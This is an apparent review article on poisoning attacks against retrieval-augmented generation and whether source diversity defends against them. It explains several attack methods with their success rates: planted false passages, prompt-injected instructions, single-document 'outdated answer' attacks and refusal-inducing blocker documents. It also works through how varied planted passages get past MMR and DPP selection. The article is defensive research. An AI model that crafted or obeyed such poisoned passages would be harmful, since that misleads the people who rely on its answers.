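# Does source diversity in retrieval make language model answers robust to poisoned documents?

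## Retrieval, planted documents and the meanings of diversity

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document collection and uses them to answer a question. The collection, or corpus, may be a company's files, an encyclopedia or the open web. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training data, and it sometimes invents facts. A collection that its operator can update eases both problems. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes consumer services such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI answers as RAG systems.

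Anyone who can add documents to the corpus can try to steer the answers, which security researchers call corpus poisoning. One proposed protection is to draw passages from varied sources, on the reasoning that an attacker rarely controls many of them. How well this works depends heavily on what "varied" means. It can describe the passages' wording, the positions they support, the sites they come from or how independent their origins are.

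### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study that much later work builds on, uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" We can follow the same question through the system here.

Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into passages, often of about a hundred words. An encoder, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One encoder that Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, use gives 1,024 numbers to each of 21 million Wikipedia passages. ("Sybil" is the security term for one party posing as several.)

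When the question comes in, the retriever computes an embedding for it too and compares this with the embedding of every passage. The comparison yields one similarity score per passage, usually the dot product of the two lists (multiply them number by number and add up) or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this as

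R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

where q is the question, D the corpus, Dᵢ one of its passages, E the encoder and σ the similarity function.

Zou and colleagues set k = 5. For the question about OpenAI, the five passages might be an encyclopedia entry on Sam Altman, a page on the company's history and three news reports about its leadership. Software puts them in a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. A language model, called the reader, receives the prompt and outputs "Sam Altman".

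The similarity score measures how close a passage is to the question, but not whether the passage is true or who wrote it. Many systems add a second stage. In one of Lee and Kim's pipelines, a keyword search picks 1,000 candidates, then a slower neural model reorders them and keeps ten. Commercial services may also weigh credibility at this stage, according to Liu and colleagues, but outsiders cannot see how.

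A context of five passages is small but realistic. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that AI search engines cite an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains per answer, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains on a traditional results page. The number varies widely between products. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports 4.5 pages per prompt for Copilot and 17.8 for ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues found between 6.5 and 52 citations per question across ten platforms. Citations are only a rough guide to k, since the model may receive pages that the answer never cites.

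### What the attacker can do

The attacker picks a target question and a target answer, say "Tim Cook" for the question above, and writes passages intended to make the model give that answer. In the usual threat model, the attacker can only add documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) specifies that the attacker cannot delete or change existing documents, or tamper with the retriever, the reader or the question. Its attacker adds one document per question, while other studies allow three, five or six.

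This power is easy to get when the corpus draws on public sites. Liu and colleagues registered ordinary accounts on public platforms and posted about a concept they had invented. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search services cited the posts. Because no other pages covered the concept, the experiment shows how easily new documents get in but gives little evidence of how well they would compete with pages stating established facts.

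Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the retriever. With white-box access, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can calculate how changing a word affects a passage's score. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that some products use publicly available retrievers. With black-box access, the attacker lacks the parameters, but studies disagree about what else the attacker can do. Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker send queries and see the resulting rankings, whereas Zou and colleagues do not. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) counts anyone who can edit a shared wiki as a black-box attacker and treats white-box results as the upper bound on what an attack can achieve.

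### How a few documents become most of the context

The poison budget, B, is the number of passages the attacker may plant for one question. The poison occupancy is the number of planted passages among the k that are retrieved and given to the reader. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, write it as m and call a question exposed when m is at least 1. The attacker holds a retrieved majority when m is more than half of k, which means at least three passages when k = 5.

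A few planted passages can fill most of the retrieved results, even in a very large corpus. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, fewer than two per million. On average, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, or 4.8 of the five given to the language model. The size of the corpus gave almost no protection because nearly all the clean passages concern something else. A planted passage competes only with the handful that address the same question, and the attacker wrote it for that question.

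Occupancy also depends on how a study inserts the poisoned passages. Li and colleagues first placed three planted passages directly into a shortlist of 50 candidates. With k = 5, 94.1% of the questions were exposed and the attacker had a majority on 52.9%. When the passages had to get through the first keyword search like any other document, exposure fell to 76.6% and majorities to 19.9%. These lower figures are the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can publish documents but can't otherwise influence retrieval.

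### Measuring the damage

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions answered as the attacker wanted. Studies differ in how they identify a successful attack. Zou and colleagues look for the target answer anywhere in the reply. This gave success rates of 97% for both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, close to the 98% and 92% they found by reading the replies themselves. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use another language model to judge the replies. *ShieldRAG* (2026) counts a success when the reply supports the attacker's answer rather than the correct one. If the attacker's answer is Tim Cook, a search for that name would count "Sam Altman, although one source names Tim Cook" as a success, but *ShieldRAG*'s rule would not. On questions that need facts from more than one document, Li and colleagues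 found both the correct answer and the attacker's in about 22% of the replies from an undefended system.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 57.6% over exposed questions and 54.7% over all targeted questions, a small gap because nearly every question was exposed. In their test with the full keyword search, 76.6% of questions were exposed, and the success rate over those was still 51.3%. That comes to roughly 39% of all questions, plus a few on which the reader gives the target answer without seeing a planted passage. A defence that keeps planted passages out of the context, as diverse selection is supposed to, may lower the rate over all questions without lowering the rate over exposed ones.

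Clean accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly when no documents are poisoned. It is used to measure how much a defence harms ordinary performance, since a system that discards most of what it retrieves is hard to poison but not very useful.

Between the right answer and the attacker's lie two other outcomes. The reader may abstain, or it may drift to a third answer that nobody intended. Lee and Kim sort every reply into one of the four classes. For Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, with one of their two retrievers and six planted passages per question, the results were:

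| Outcome | No poison | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Attacker's answer | 1.2% | 17.6% |
| Abstention | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| Drift | 31.7% | 33.2% |

Lee and Kim report that abstention and drift to other wrong answers together made up 47% to 66% of replies under attack, which the attack success rate does not count. The attack did not cause most of this, because the combined share was higher without poison for all five of their reader models. Part of it comes from strict answer matching, since a looser rule raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 points. The categories are more informative when a defence is in use. Li and colleagues took questions on which the attack had succeeded and removed the most suspicious group of passages. Replies then gave the attacker's answer on 12.2% of these questions, the correct answer on only 21.0%, and another wrong answer on 60.8%.

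### Four meanings of diversity

Suppose a company issues a press release stating that its new battery lasts twenty hours, and six news sites reprint it. If a system retrieves all six pages, the passages have perfect publisher diversity because each comes from a different site. Their textual diversity, the variety in wording or meaning that software usually measures as distance between embeddings, is close to zero. If an editor at each site rewrites the release, only textual diversity increases. Viewpoint diversity, the variety in the positions or answers that the passages support, is zero in both cases.

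Reports are independent in origin when they do not come from the same observation, document or author. Here all six pages come from one document, so the twenty-hour claim rests on one party's word. A laboratory that ran its own test of the battery would supply a second origin, even if its report used much the same words and appeared on one of the same six sites.

Reprinting on this scale is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles by their overlapping five-word sequences and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. They found 670 groups of near-copies spanning six to ten outlets and another 165 spanning more than ten. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were news-agency copy, 40 came from papers with a common owner, 22 from syndication and 8 from press releases; most of the rest were false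 matches.

Rewording makes a text's origin hard to detect. The same software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten with every fact kept. *Rewrite the News* (2026), which traces text from the Slovenian agency STA and 15 foreign agencies, reports that journalists also usually restructure and paraphrase agency text rather than copy it word for word. Low similarity between two passages is therefore weak evidence that they have separate origins.

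Viewpoint diversity is also different from textual diversity. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, point out that documents on one side of a controversy can use different arguments and different words, so a selection rule that rewards dissimilar text may return five distinct essays for the same side. On a factual question, a viewpoint is an answer, so a rule that requires varied answers reserves places for wrong ones, and an attacker may be the only source of wrong answers.

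Even the count of publishers is less reliable than it seems, because in practice software counts domains. A domain where anyone can post may have many unrelated authors, and a single author can post on many domains.

### The case for diversity at its strongest

The best argument for source diversity is that it limits how many poisoned passages can reach the model. If the system accepts at most c passages from any one source and the attacker controls s sources, poisoned passages can fill at most c × s places in the context, however many the attacker plants and however closely they fit the question. With k = 5, one passage per source and an attacker who controls two sources, the attacker gets at most two places and can never hold a majority. The limit holds even if the attacker has white-box access to the retriever, and the system does not have to work out which passages are true. Once the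 attacker's sources have reached their limits, gaining another place requires controlling another source, rather than just planting another document.

Zhang and colleagues added more passages supporting the correct answers to standard test collections. The success rate of Zou and colleagues' black-box attack then fell from 62% to 11% of questions in one collection and from 81% to 20% in another. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the more diverse and redundant correct texts, but they varied the amount of good evidence and did not test the effect of the number of separate sources. The result shows that correct passages can crowd out planted ones, but not whether a variety of sources would do the same. A more carefully optimised attack still succeeded on about half the questions.

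The argument also assumes that planted passages influence the answer in proportion to their share of the context. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of planted passages while keeping the question and the clean passages fixed. The reader, a small model with 7 billion parameters, gave the attacker's answer 6.4% of the time with no planted passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three. Because most of the increase came with the first passage, a cap that cut the number of planted passages from three to one would have lowered the attack's success rate by only 9.4 percentage points for this reader. Larger models may behave differently.

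Everything else depends on s being small. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14, and within 28 minutes it had published their invented research topic on five public platforms. With a limit of one passage per site and k = 5, five sites are enough to fill the context.

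## How poisoning attacks enter the retrieved set and change the answer

To change an answer, a planted passage must rank among the top k for the question and then lead the language model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question ranks very high but supplies no answer, while a persuasive false article may share too little wording with the question to be retrieved.

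Attacks also differ in how many retrieved passages they need. Limiting each source to one passage can stop an attack that needs most of the context, but an attack that needs only one passage is already within that limit.

### A passage in two parts

PoisonedRAG, the attack that Zou and colleagues designed, meets the two conditions with two pieces of text placed one after the other:

P = S ⊕ I

I carries the false claim, and S attracts the retriever. To produce I, which comes first, the attacker gives a language model the question and the target answer, and the model writes about 30 words supporting that answer. The attacker then gives the model this text as its only context and asks the question. If the reply is not the target answer, the model writes a new text, up to 50 times. GPT-4 needed between one and three queries per passage on average. The attacker expects that a text that works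 alone will probably also work next to other passages.

How the attacker makes S depends on access to the retriever. In the black-box version, S is the question itself, since no other text resembles the question more closely. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and swaps words to raise the whole passage's similarity score. The extra access gained the attacker almost nothing. With Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, both versions succeeded on 97% of targets from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia.

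Zou and colleagues also planted each piece on its own. The table shows the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, and the attack success rate. MS MARCO is a collection of Bing searches and web pages.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: places filled | Natural Questions: success | MS MARCO: places filled | MS MARCO: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
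| False text only | 48% | 69% | 36% | 57% |
| Both | 96% | 97% | 89% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the false text filled 99% of the places even without S. Those questions tend to be long and to name the people or works involved, which probably makes any text about them similar enough to the question to be retrieved.

These results date from 2024, and Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran the attack from its original code, using GPT-5 mini to write the planted passages and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer the questions. With five planted passages per question and no defence, the black-box version succeeded on 89% to 91% of HotpotQA questions and 86% to 92% of Natural Questions. They scored the attack more strictly than the original study did, counting a reply that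 contained both the target answer and the correct answer as a failed attack. Lenient scoring therefore does not explain the high original figures, though the replication tested only small models as answerers.

Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that copying the question into planted passages also makes them easy to filter, because it leaves traces in the wording and the embedding. Their own attack instead hides the false text among harmless material. When Zou and colleagues reworded the user's question before retrieval as a defense, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

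### Passages optimised for the retriever

An older family of attacks works on the retrieval condition alone. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for a passage that would rank high for a broad range of questions, including questions the attacker had never seen. Given a set Q of sample questions, they searched for the passage a with the highest average similarity to all of them:

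a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a′)

E_q and E_p are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages. The search begins with a random 50-token passage from the corpus (a token is a word or part of a word). At each of 5,000 steps, the program picks one token and uses the gradient, the direction in which the similarity rises fastest, to estimate which replacement would raise the similarity most. To make several passages, the attacker groups sample questions with similar embeddings and optimises one passage for each group.

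Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results, regardless of what the language model would then answer. Against Contriever, a widely used neural retriever, a single passage succeeded for 84% of unseen questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and using ten passages raised the rate to 98%. The attack was much less effective against other retrievers. Against a version of Contriever trained further on search data, a single passage succeeded for only 0.5% of questions, though 50 passages raised the rate to 81%. Against DPR, another neural retriever, 50 passages succeeded for 19%. BM25, the standard keyword search method, did not return the planted passages for any question.

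Passages optimised for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on the most closely related retriever and never on one from a different family, so the attacker needs to know which retriever is in use.

This attack rarely makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, the optimised passages filled at least 97% of the retrieved places, yet the target answer appeared for only 1% to 3% of questions. Chen and colleagues found rates between 0% and 8%. The passages are close to gibberish, so adding more of them doesn't strengthen the support for any answer. They can still push clean passages out of the context, and an attacker can attach a message to them. Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimised the rest; ten such passages reached the top 20 for 60% of questions. The method is now used mainly in white-box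 versions of later attacks, to make S.

### False text and embedded instructions

When the planted text is plausible but false, an attack's success depends strongly on how many of the retrieved passages are planted. Zou and colleagues varied this number among the five passages given to PaLM 2. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 48% with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. The rate rose similarly on the other two datasets.

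Attack success rises much more steeply with each added passage here than in Li and colleagues' test, where the first planted passage had most of the effect and the second and third added little. The two tests used different readers and different designs. Zou and colleagues replaced a clean passage with each additional planted one until no clean evidence was left, while Li and colleagues kept the clean evidence fixed. A limit per source would remove planted passages and free their places for others, so Zou and colleagues' design is closer to the effect of such a limit. By their figures, cutting the planted passages from three to one would lower attack success from 84% to 48%, provided the passages that move up are as useful as the clean ones in the test.

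An instruction attack plants a command instead of a claim, telling the model to give the target answer whenever the question is asked. This is a form of prompt injection, the practice of hiding commands in material that a model reads as data. The passage must meet the same retrieval condition as false text, which the attacker usually achieves by including the question in the command, but it does not have to be believable as evidence to meet the generation condition.

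Two studies from 2026 allow a rough comparison of attacks that plant different numbers of passages, because both used Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, Contriever as the retriever and k = 5. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, planted one passage per question, and Chen and colleagues planted five.

| Attack | Dataset | One passage (Zhao and colleagues) | Five passages (Chen and colleagues) |
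|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 34% | 86% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 33% | 90% |
| Instruction | Natural Questions | 49% | 40% |
| Instruction | HotpotQA | 56% | 49% |

The studies used different questions, and Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge the replies, while Chen and colleagues matched strings. The small declines for the instruction attack are therefore not evidence that repeating a command weakens it. The gap for PoisonedRAG is too wide for such differences alone to explain. A false claim becomes much more effective when more passages repeat it, while a command seems to work about as well the first time as the fifth. Limiting how many passages an attacker can get into the retrieved set should therefore help a good deal against false text but very little against instructions, which have to be stopped by the reader or by a filter that recognises commands.

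### Attacks with a single document

Several groups have designed false text that can work without outnumbering the relevant passages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first checked how many relevant passages PoisonedRAG's planted text competes with. They retrieved five passages from the clean corpus for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o mini judge which were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. Five planted passages outnumber these, but planting that many takes effort and makes detection more likely.

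The CorruptRAG attack counters competing evidence with a single passage that states the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the target answer as the latest finding. In a second version, a language model rewrites these statements as ordinary prose so that the false fact can also affect answers to related questions.

Zhao and colleagues take the idea further with an attack called MONOLOGUE. The attacker first asks the live system six questions to learn which institutions and dates it relies on and where its answers acknowledge gaps in the record. A model on the attacker's own computer then writes a passage that presents the correct answer as the established one but reports an official correction to it. The attacker publishes the passage only after other local models check that it reads well and persuades a stand-in reader. For a question about the number of episodes in a season of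 the television series *Chicago Fire*, the passage gave the usual count of 23, then cited a dated production record that put the count at 24. The reader answered 24. The attack in *ToxicRAG*, developed independently, uses a similar claim that the correct answer has been superseded.

With one planted passage and no defence, MONOLOGUE succeeded on 82% of targets in both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but on only 40% in MS MARCO. The second version of CorruptRAG reached 65% on Natural Questions, 49% on HotpotQA and 60% on MS MARCO. AuthChain, which surrounds the false claim with a chain of evidence from apparent authorities, reached 58%, 63% and 33% on the same datasets. PoisonedRAG with a single passage succeeded on between 14% and 34% of targets.

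A poisoned passage that mentions the correct answer may lead the model to output that answer. Zou and colleagues found that this was one reason for their own attack's failures. One of their passages described a world in which chemists had renamed the acetate ion the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 still answered "acetate ion". The later attacks include a reason to prefer the attacker's answer.

A limit of one passage per source does not stop these attacks, because they use no more than one passage from each source. Additional clean sources may also help less than usual. If four passages give the old figure and a poisoned one reports that it has since been corrected, a reader could not rule out the correction, because older sources would still give the old figure after a real one. Evidence against the supposed correction would have to come from an independent source published after it. Selecting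 diverse sources does not favor such a source unless the selection takes dates into account.

### Documents that make the system refuse

Blocker documents are meant to cause a refusal instead of a wrong answer. One part of the planted text gets it retrieved in one of the usual ways, and a second part is meant to make the answering model reply that it does not know. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to create the second part. The attacker can insert an instruction to refuse, have a language model write text that leads to a refusal, or repeatedly alter a text and keep the changes that bring the system's reply closer to a refusal. In their tests on Natural Questions, these methods blocked 85%, 87% and 59% of the targeted questions, respectively.

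Related attacks are meant to make the system refuse every question that contains a chosen phrase, such as a company's name. AgentPoison blocked 99% of these questions. BadRAG blocked 35% and Phantom blocked none, both far below what their designers had reported.

In principle, a single retrieved blocker can stop the reader model from answering. It only has to lead the model to conclude that the question is unanswerable or unsafe, so it does not need to establish a rival answer or have other passages agree with it. Zhang and colleagues planted five blockers per question, so the measured rates do not show how often one would be enough. Source diversity could help here mostly by ensuring that some good passages remain in the context, but the model must still be willing to use them.

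### Thirteen attacks under the same conditions

Attacks are hard to compare across studies when the questions, readers and scoring all differ. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on the same system. Seven of the attacks aim for a chosen answer, three for a refusal, and three for a refusal after a trigger phrase. For each aim, there are 100 questions per dataset to which the clean system does not already give the attacker's answer. Contriever retrieves the top five passages, and GPT-4o mini is both the reader and the judge. Every attack used five planted passages per question, including those designed to work with one.

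On Natural Questions, attacks that aim for a chosen answer succeeded 51% to 97% of the time. Simple instruction attacks succeeded most often, at 94% and 97%, while PoisonedRAG reached only 62%. Chen and colleagues later found the opposite order with their open models. PoisonedRAG's passages filled 96% of the retrieved places in the benchmark too, so retrieval doesn't explain its lower success rate. Zhang and colleagues trace the shortfall largely to the model that wrote the false text. GPT-4o mini often failed to produce a convincing passage within the permitted attempts. When GPT-4 wrote the passages instead, the success rate against the same reader model rose to 79%. The strength of false text therefore depends on the model the attacker uses to write it, and such models have since become much cheaper and better.

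All ten readers in the benchmark were vulnerable, though Claude was clearly the most resistant. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their ranking is a poor guide to current models. The attacks also worked against systems that retrieve images and against agents, which use retrieved examples to plan actions. They were less effective in conversations, where the system rewrites the question using earlier turns, and against systems that skip retrieval when the model does not need it. None of the seven defences stopped every attack without reducing accuracy, and filters that look for unnatural text had almost no effect.

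Extra correct passages protected PoisonedRAG's targets largely by displacing planted passages during retrieval. Adding five for each targeted question in Natural Questions reduced the planted share of retrieved passages from 96% to 48%. Adding 30 reduced that share to 19% and the attack's success rate to 3%. However, the added passages were unusually likely to be retrieved, because GPT-4o mini had written them to support the correct answer and the researchers had put the question at the start of each, as the attacker does. Ordinary web pages rarely begin with the user's exact question.

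The rewritten version of CorruptRAG shows how much the quality of each passage matters under these conditions. With five correct passages added, it filled 40% of the places and succeeded on 50% of questions, while PoisonedRAG filled 48% and succeeded on only 11%. With 30 added, the rewritten CorruptRAG filled 17% of the places and still succeeded on 20% of questions.

### How many planted passages arrive

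An attack can succeed only if the retriever returns enough of its passages. Zou and colleagues planted five passages and repeated the question in each, so their passages nearly filled the context. Li and colleagues planted three per question, using Qwen2.5-7B to write them in the style of an encyclopedia and make the same false claim in different words. Their two set-ups, described earlier, differ in how many tests these passages have to pass.

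Passages placed directly into the shortlist are ranked only by Contriever, which picks the best five. This corresponds to an attacker whose text enters the system after the first search, for instance through a separate feed. Passages in the corpus must first outrank millions of others in BM25's keyword search. This extra step cut exposure from 94.1% to 76.6% and majorities from 52.9% to 19.9%.

The keyword stage more often removes some of the planted passages than all of them. Among questions with at least one planted passage in the context, the share with all three drops from 56% to 26%. This substantially hinders an attack that needs a majority. However, Li and colleagues' reader was nearly as easy to mislead with one planted passage as with three, so the attack's success rate on these questions hardly changed. Replacing Contriever with a slower model that reads the question and each passage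 together helped somewhat more, lowering that rate from 55.8% to 47.0%.

Whether keyword search or neural retrieval is safer depends on how the planted passage is written. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of dataset, retriever, k, passage length, reader and database. Their planted passages open with the question and repeat its main terms, which helps them rank highly in BM25, a keyword retriever. Compared with BM25, a neural retriever lowered the chance that a planted passage was among the results by 4 percentage points, and a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by 17. Zhong and colleagues' gibberish passages, however, worked against neural retrievers but not against BM25. If a system combines retrievers with different weaknesses, a planted passage has to rank well in several of them at once,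 but a fluent passage that contains the question probably can.

Pereira and colleagues also found that raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance of retrieving a planted passage by 9 points. Retrieving more passages also leaves more room for clean evidence, so a higher k can make the answer either more or less vulnerable to poisoning.

The experiment with a second database comes closest to testing an additional source. Adding a clean second database lowered the planted passage by about 1.7 places on average, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the attacker poisoned both databases. The second database was a copy of the first, so it added no new origin, publisher or viewpoint. It may have helped simply because each good passage appeared twice and took up two places above the planted one.

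## Selecting diverse passages and what it does to poison

Besides adding a second database, a system can put more good passages in front of the reader by choosing differently among the candidates its search has found. Many systems fetch 50 or 100 passages and give the reader only k of them. Plain ranking takes the k most relevant, which helps an attacker who wrote several passages for the question. A diversity rule gives up some relevance so that the chosen passages differ from one another. How much this hinders the attacker depends on what the rule compares.

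### Rules that compare wording

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, fills the places one at a time. At each step it takes the candidate d with the highest value of

λ · rel(d) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s), with the maximum over all s in S

Here rel(d) is the candidate's similarity to the question, S is the set of passages already chosen, and sim is the similarity between two passages, usually the cosine of their embeddings. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the rule ranks passages only by their similarity to the question, and lower values penalise similarity to the chosen passages more. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, include MMR as a single switch, off by default. Neither toolkit offers guidance on when to turn it on, according to *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo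 and colleagues, 2026).

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores whole sets of passages. It builds a table whose entry for passages i and j is rel(i) · sim(i, j) · rel(j), and a set's score is the determinant of its part of the table. For two passages this comes to

rel(1)² · rel(2)² · (1 − sim²)

The score is high when both passages are relevant and falls to zero when they are identical. A pool of 100 passages has a vast number of subsets, so software usually adds passages one by one, each time choosing the one that gives the largest determinant.

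Near-duplicate removal is a cruder method. It goes down the ranking and drops any passage whose similarity to one already kept exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.95. It does not penalize similarity below the cutoff.

All of these rules enforce textual diversity. Embeddings reflect meaning as well as wording, but they are a poor measure of whether two passages agree. "Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI" and "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" contradict each other but are almost identical in wording, and two long articles that both name Tim Cook may have little else in common.

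### Three planted passages and three places

Suppose the pool holds six candidate passages and the reader will receive three. The attacker planted three of the six, with relevance scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. The clean passages have scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75. Any two clean passages have a similarity of 0.5, and a clean passage and a planted one have a similarity of 0.4. Ranking by relevance alone selects all three planted passages.

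MMR with λ = 0.5 also starts with the planted passage at 0.90, since there is nothing yet to compare it with. The other two places depend on how closely the planted passages resemble each other:

| Place | Candidate | Planted passages alike at 0.95 | Planted passages alike at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Next planted | 0.445 − 0.475 = −0.030 | 0.445 − 0.275 = 0.170 |
| Second | Best clean | 0.400 − 0.200 = **0.200** | 0.400 − 0.200 = **0.200** |
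| Third | Next planted | −0.030 | **0.170** |
| Third | Next clean | 0.390 − 0.250 = **0.140** | 0.390 − 0.250 = 0.140 |

If the planted passages are near-copies, MMR keeps one and fills the other two places with clean passages. If the attacker varies them until their similarity is 0.55, a second planted passage takes the third place, giving the attacker a majority. The planted passages still resemble each other slightly more than the clean ones do, but their higher relevance outweighs the difference. If their similarity falls below 0.48, the attacker gets all three places back.

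The weight λ matters as much as the wording of the planted passages. Planted passages with a similarity of 0.55 to one another fill the whole context at λ = 0.7, and even the near-copies fill it at λ = 0.9.

The rule also penalises clean passages that agree with each other. Suppose the three clean passages are reprints of one agency story, with a similarity of 0.9. After MMR has chosen one planted and one clean passage, the next reprint scores 0.390 − 0.450 = −0.060. The planted near-copy scores −0.030, so MMR chooses it instead, and the attacker gets a majority without rewording anything. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the correct passages that protected targets all supported the same answer and opened with the same question, so a strict diversity rule might have discarded many of them.

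MMR can even bring in poison that plain ranking would leave out. If a single planted passage of relevance 0.70 replaces the three planted passages, plain ranking puts it fourth, behind all the clean passages. But after choosing the best clean passage, MMR gives the planted one a score of 0.350 − 0.200 = 0.150 and the next clean one 0.140. The planted passage comes second because it is unlike the others.

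In the original example, a greedy DPP picks the same number of planted passages as MMR with λ = 0.5. When the planted passages are near-copies, the leading one scores 0.06 when paired with a second planted passage and 0.44 when paired with the best clean one, so the DPP picks the clean passage second. When the similarity between planted passages is 0.55, the planted pair scores 0.45, which is just enough for the DPP to pick the second planted passage. It then picks a clean passage third.

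### Rules that compare positions or publishers

Intent-aware selection starts from a list of aspects that the results should cover. Search engines developed it for ambiguous queries: someone who types "jaguar" may want the animal or the car. To enforce viewpoint diversity, the designer uses positions or candidate answers as the aspects. A common version chooses, at each step, the passage d with the largest

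gain(d) = Σₐ w(a) · V(d, a) · Π (1 − V(s, a)), with the product over all s in S

The weight w(a) is the importance of aspect a, and V(d, a), between 0 and 1, is how well passage d serves it. Once the set has a good passage for an aspect, another for the same aspect adds little. In the example, suppose the two aspects are the true answer and the attacker's answer, with equal weights, and use relevance for V. The leading planted passage goes first. A second planted passage would then add 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.10, or about 0.04, while the best clean passage adds 0.40 and takes second place. The next clean passage adds about 0.08, still more than the second planted one, so the attacker gets only one of the first three places, however varied the planted texts are.

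A cap on passages per publisher applies regardless of their content. Google introduced one for its search results in June 2019, after complaints that four or five of the top ten could come from one domain. Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results* explains that users would usually see no more than two listings from the same site. Google could still show more when its systems rated them especially relevant, an exception that Fortune (2019) links to sites with strong expertise on the topic. In a RAG system, an exception for high relevance would weaken the cap, because attackers write planted passages to score as highly relevant.

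The table applies each rule to the original six candidates. For the cap, each clean passage comes from its own site.

| Rule | Diversity it enforces | Planted passages chosen, alike at 0.95 | Planted passages chosen, alike at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance | None | 3 | 3 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | Textual | 1 | 2 |
| Greedy DPP | Textual | 1 | 2 |
| Near-duplicate removal, cutoff 0.9 | Textual | 1 | 3 |
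| Intent-aware, two answers, equal weights | Viewpoint | 1 | 1 |
| One per site, attacker on one site | Publisher | 1 | 1 |
| One per site, attacker on three sites | Publisher | 3 | 3 |

None of these rules checks whether passages have independent origins, so six rewrites of the battery press release could pass both the textual rules and the publisher cap.

### The price when nothing is poisoned

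In every system, a diversity rule does some harm on ordinary questions, which far outnumber poisoned ones. Brouillette and colleagues measured this harm by keeping the same pool of about 100 candidate passages for each question and changing only the rule that picks five of them. Their main test uses HotpotQA, where each question needs two particular Wikipedia articles. They then made the pools redundant by adding copies of passages with the sentences reordered. Half of these were copies of the needed articles. In the most redundant pools, 14.7% of all pairs of passages were near-duplicates, with a similarity above 0.95. In the figures below, Qwen3.8-27B is the model that reads the chosen passages and answers the question.

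| Rule | Needed articles found, clean pool | Needed articles found, redundant pool | Exactly correct answers, clean pool | Exactly correct answers, redundant pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance | 78.7% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 47.6% | 47.8% |

On clean pools, stronger diversification did more harm. At λ = 0.5, the weight used in the worked example, the share of needed articles found fell to 58.6% and correct answers fell to 41.6%. At λ = 0.9, both measures fell by less than one point, but in the worked example that setting let all three planted passages through. The example's numbers won't carry over to a real system, because similarity scales differ between encoders, but the same conflict will probably arise. A penalty weak enough to do little harm on clean pools may also be too weak to keep out passages written to rank at the top.

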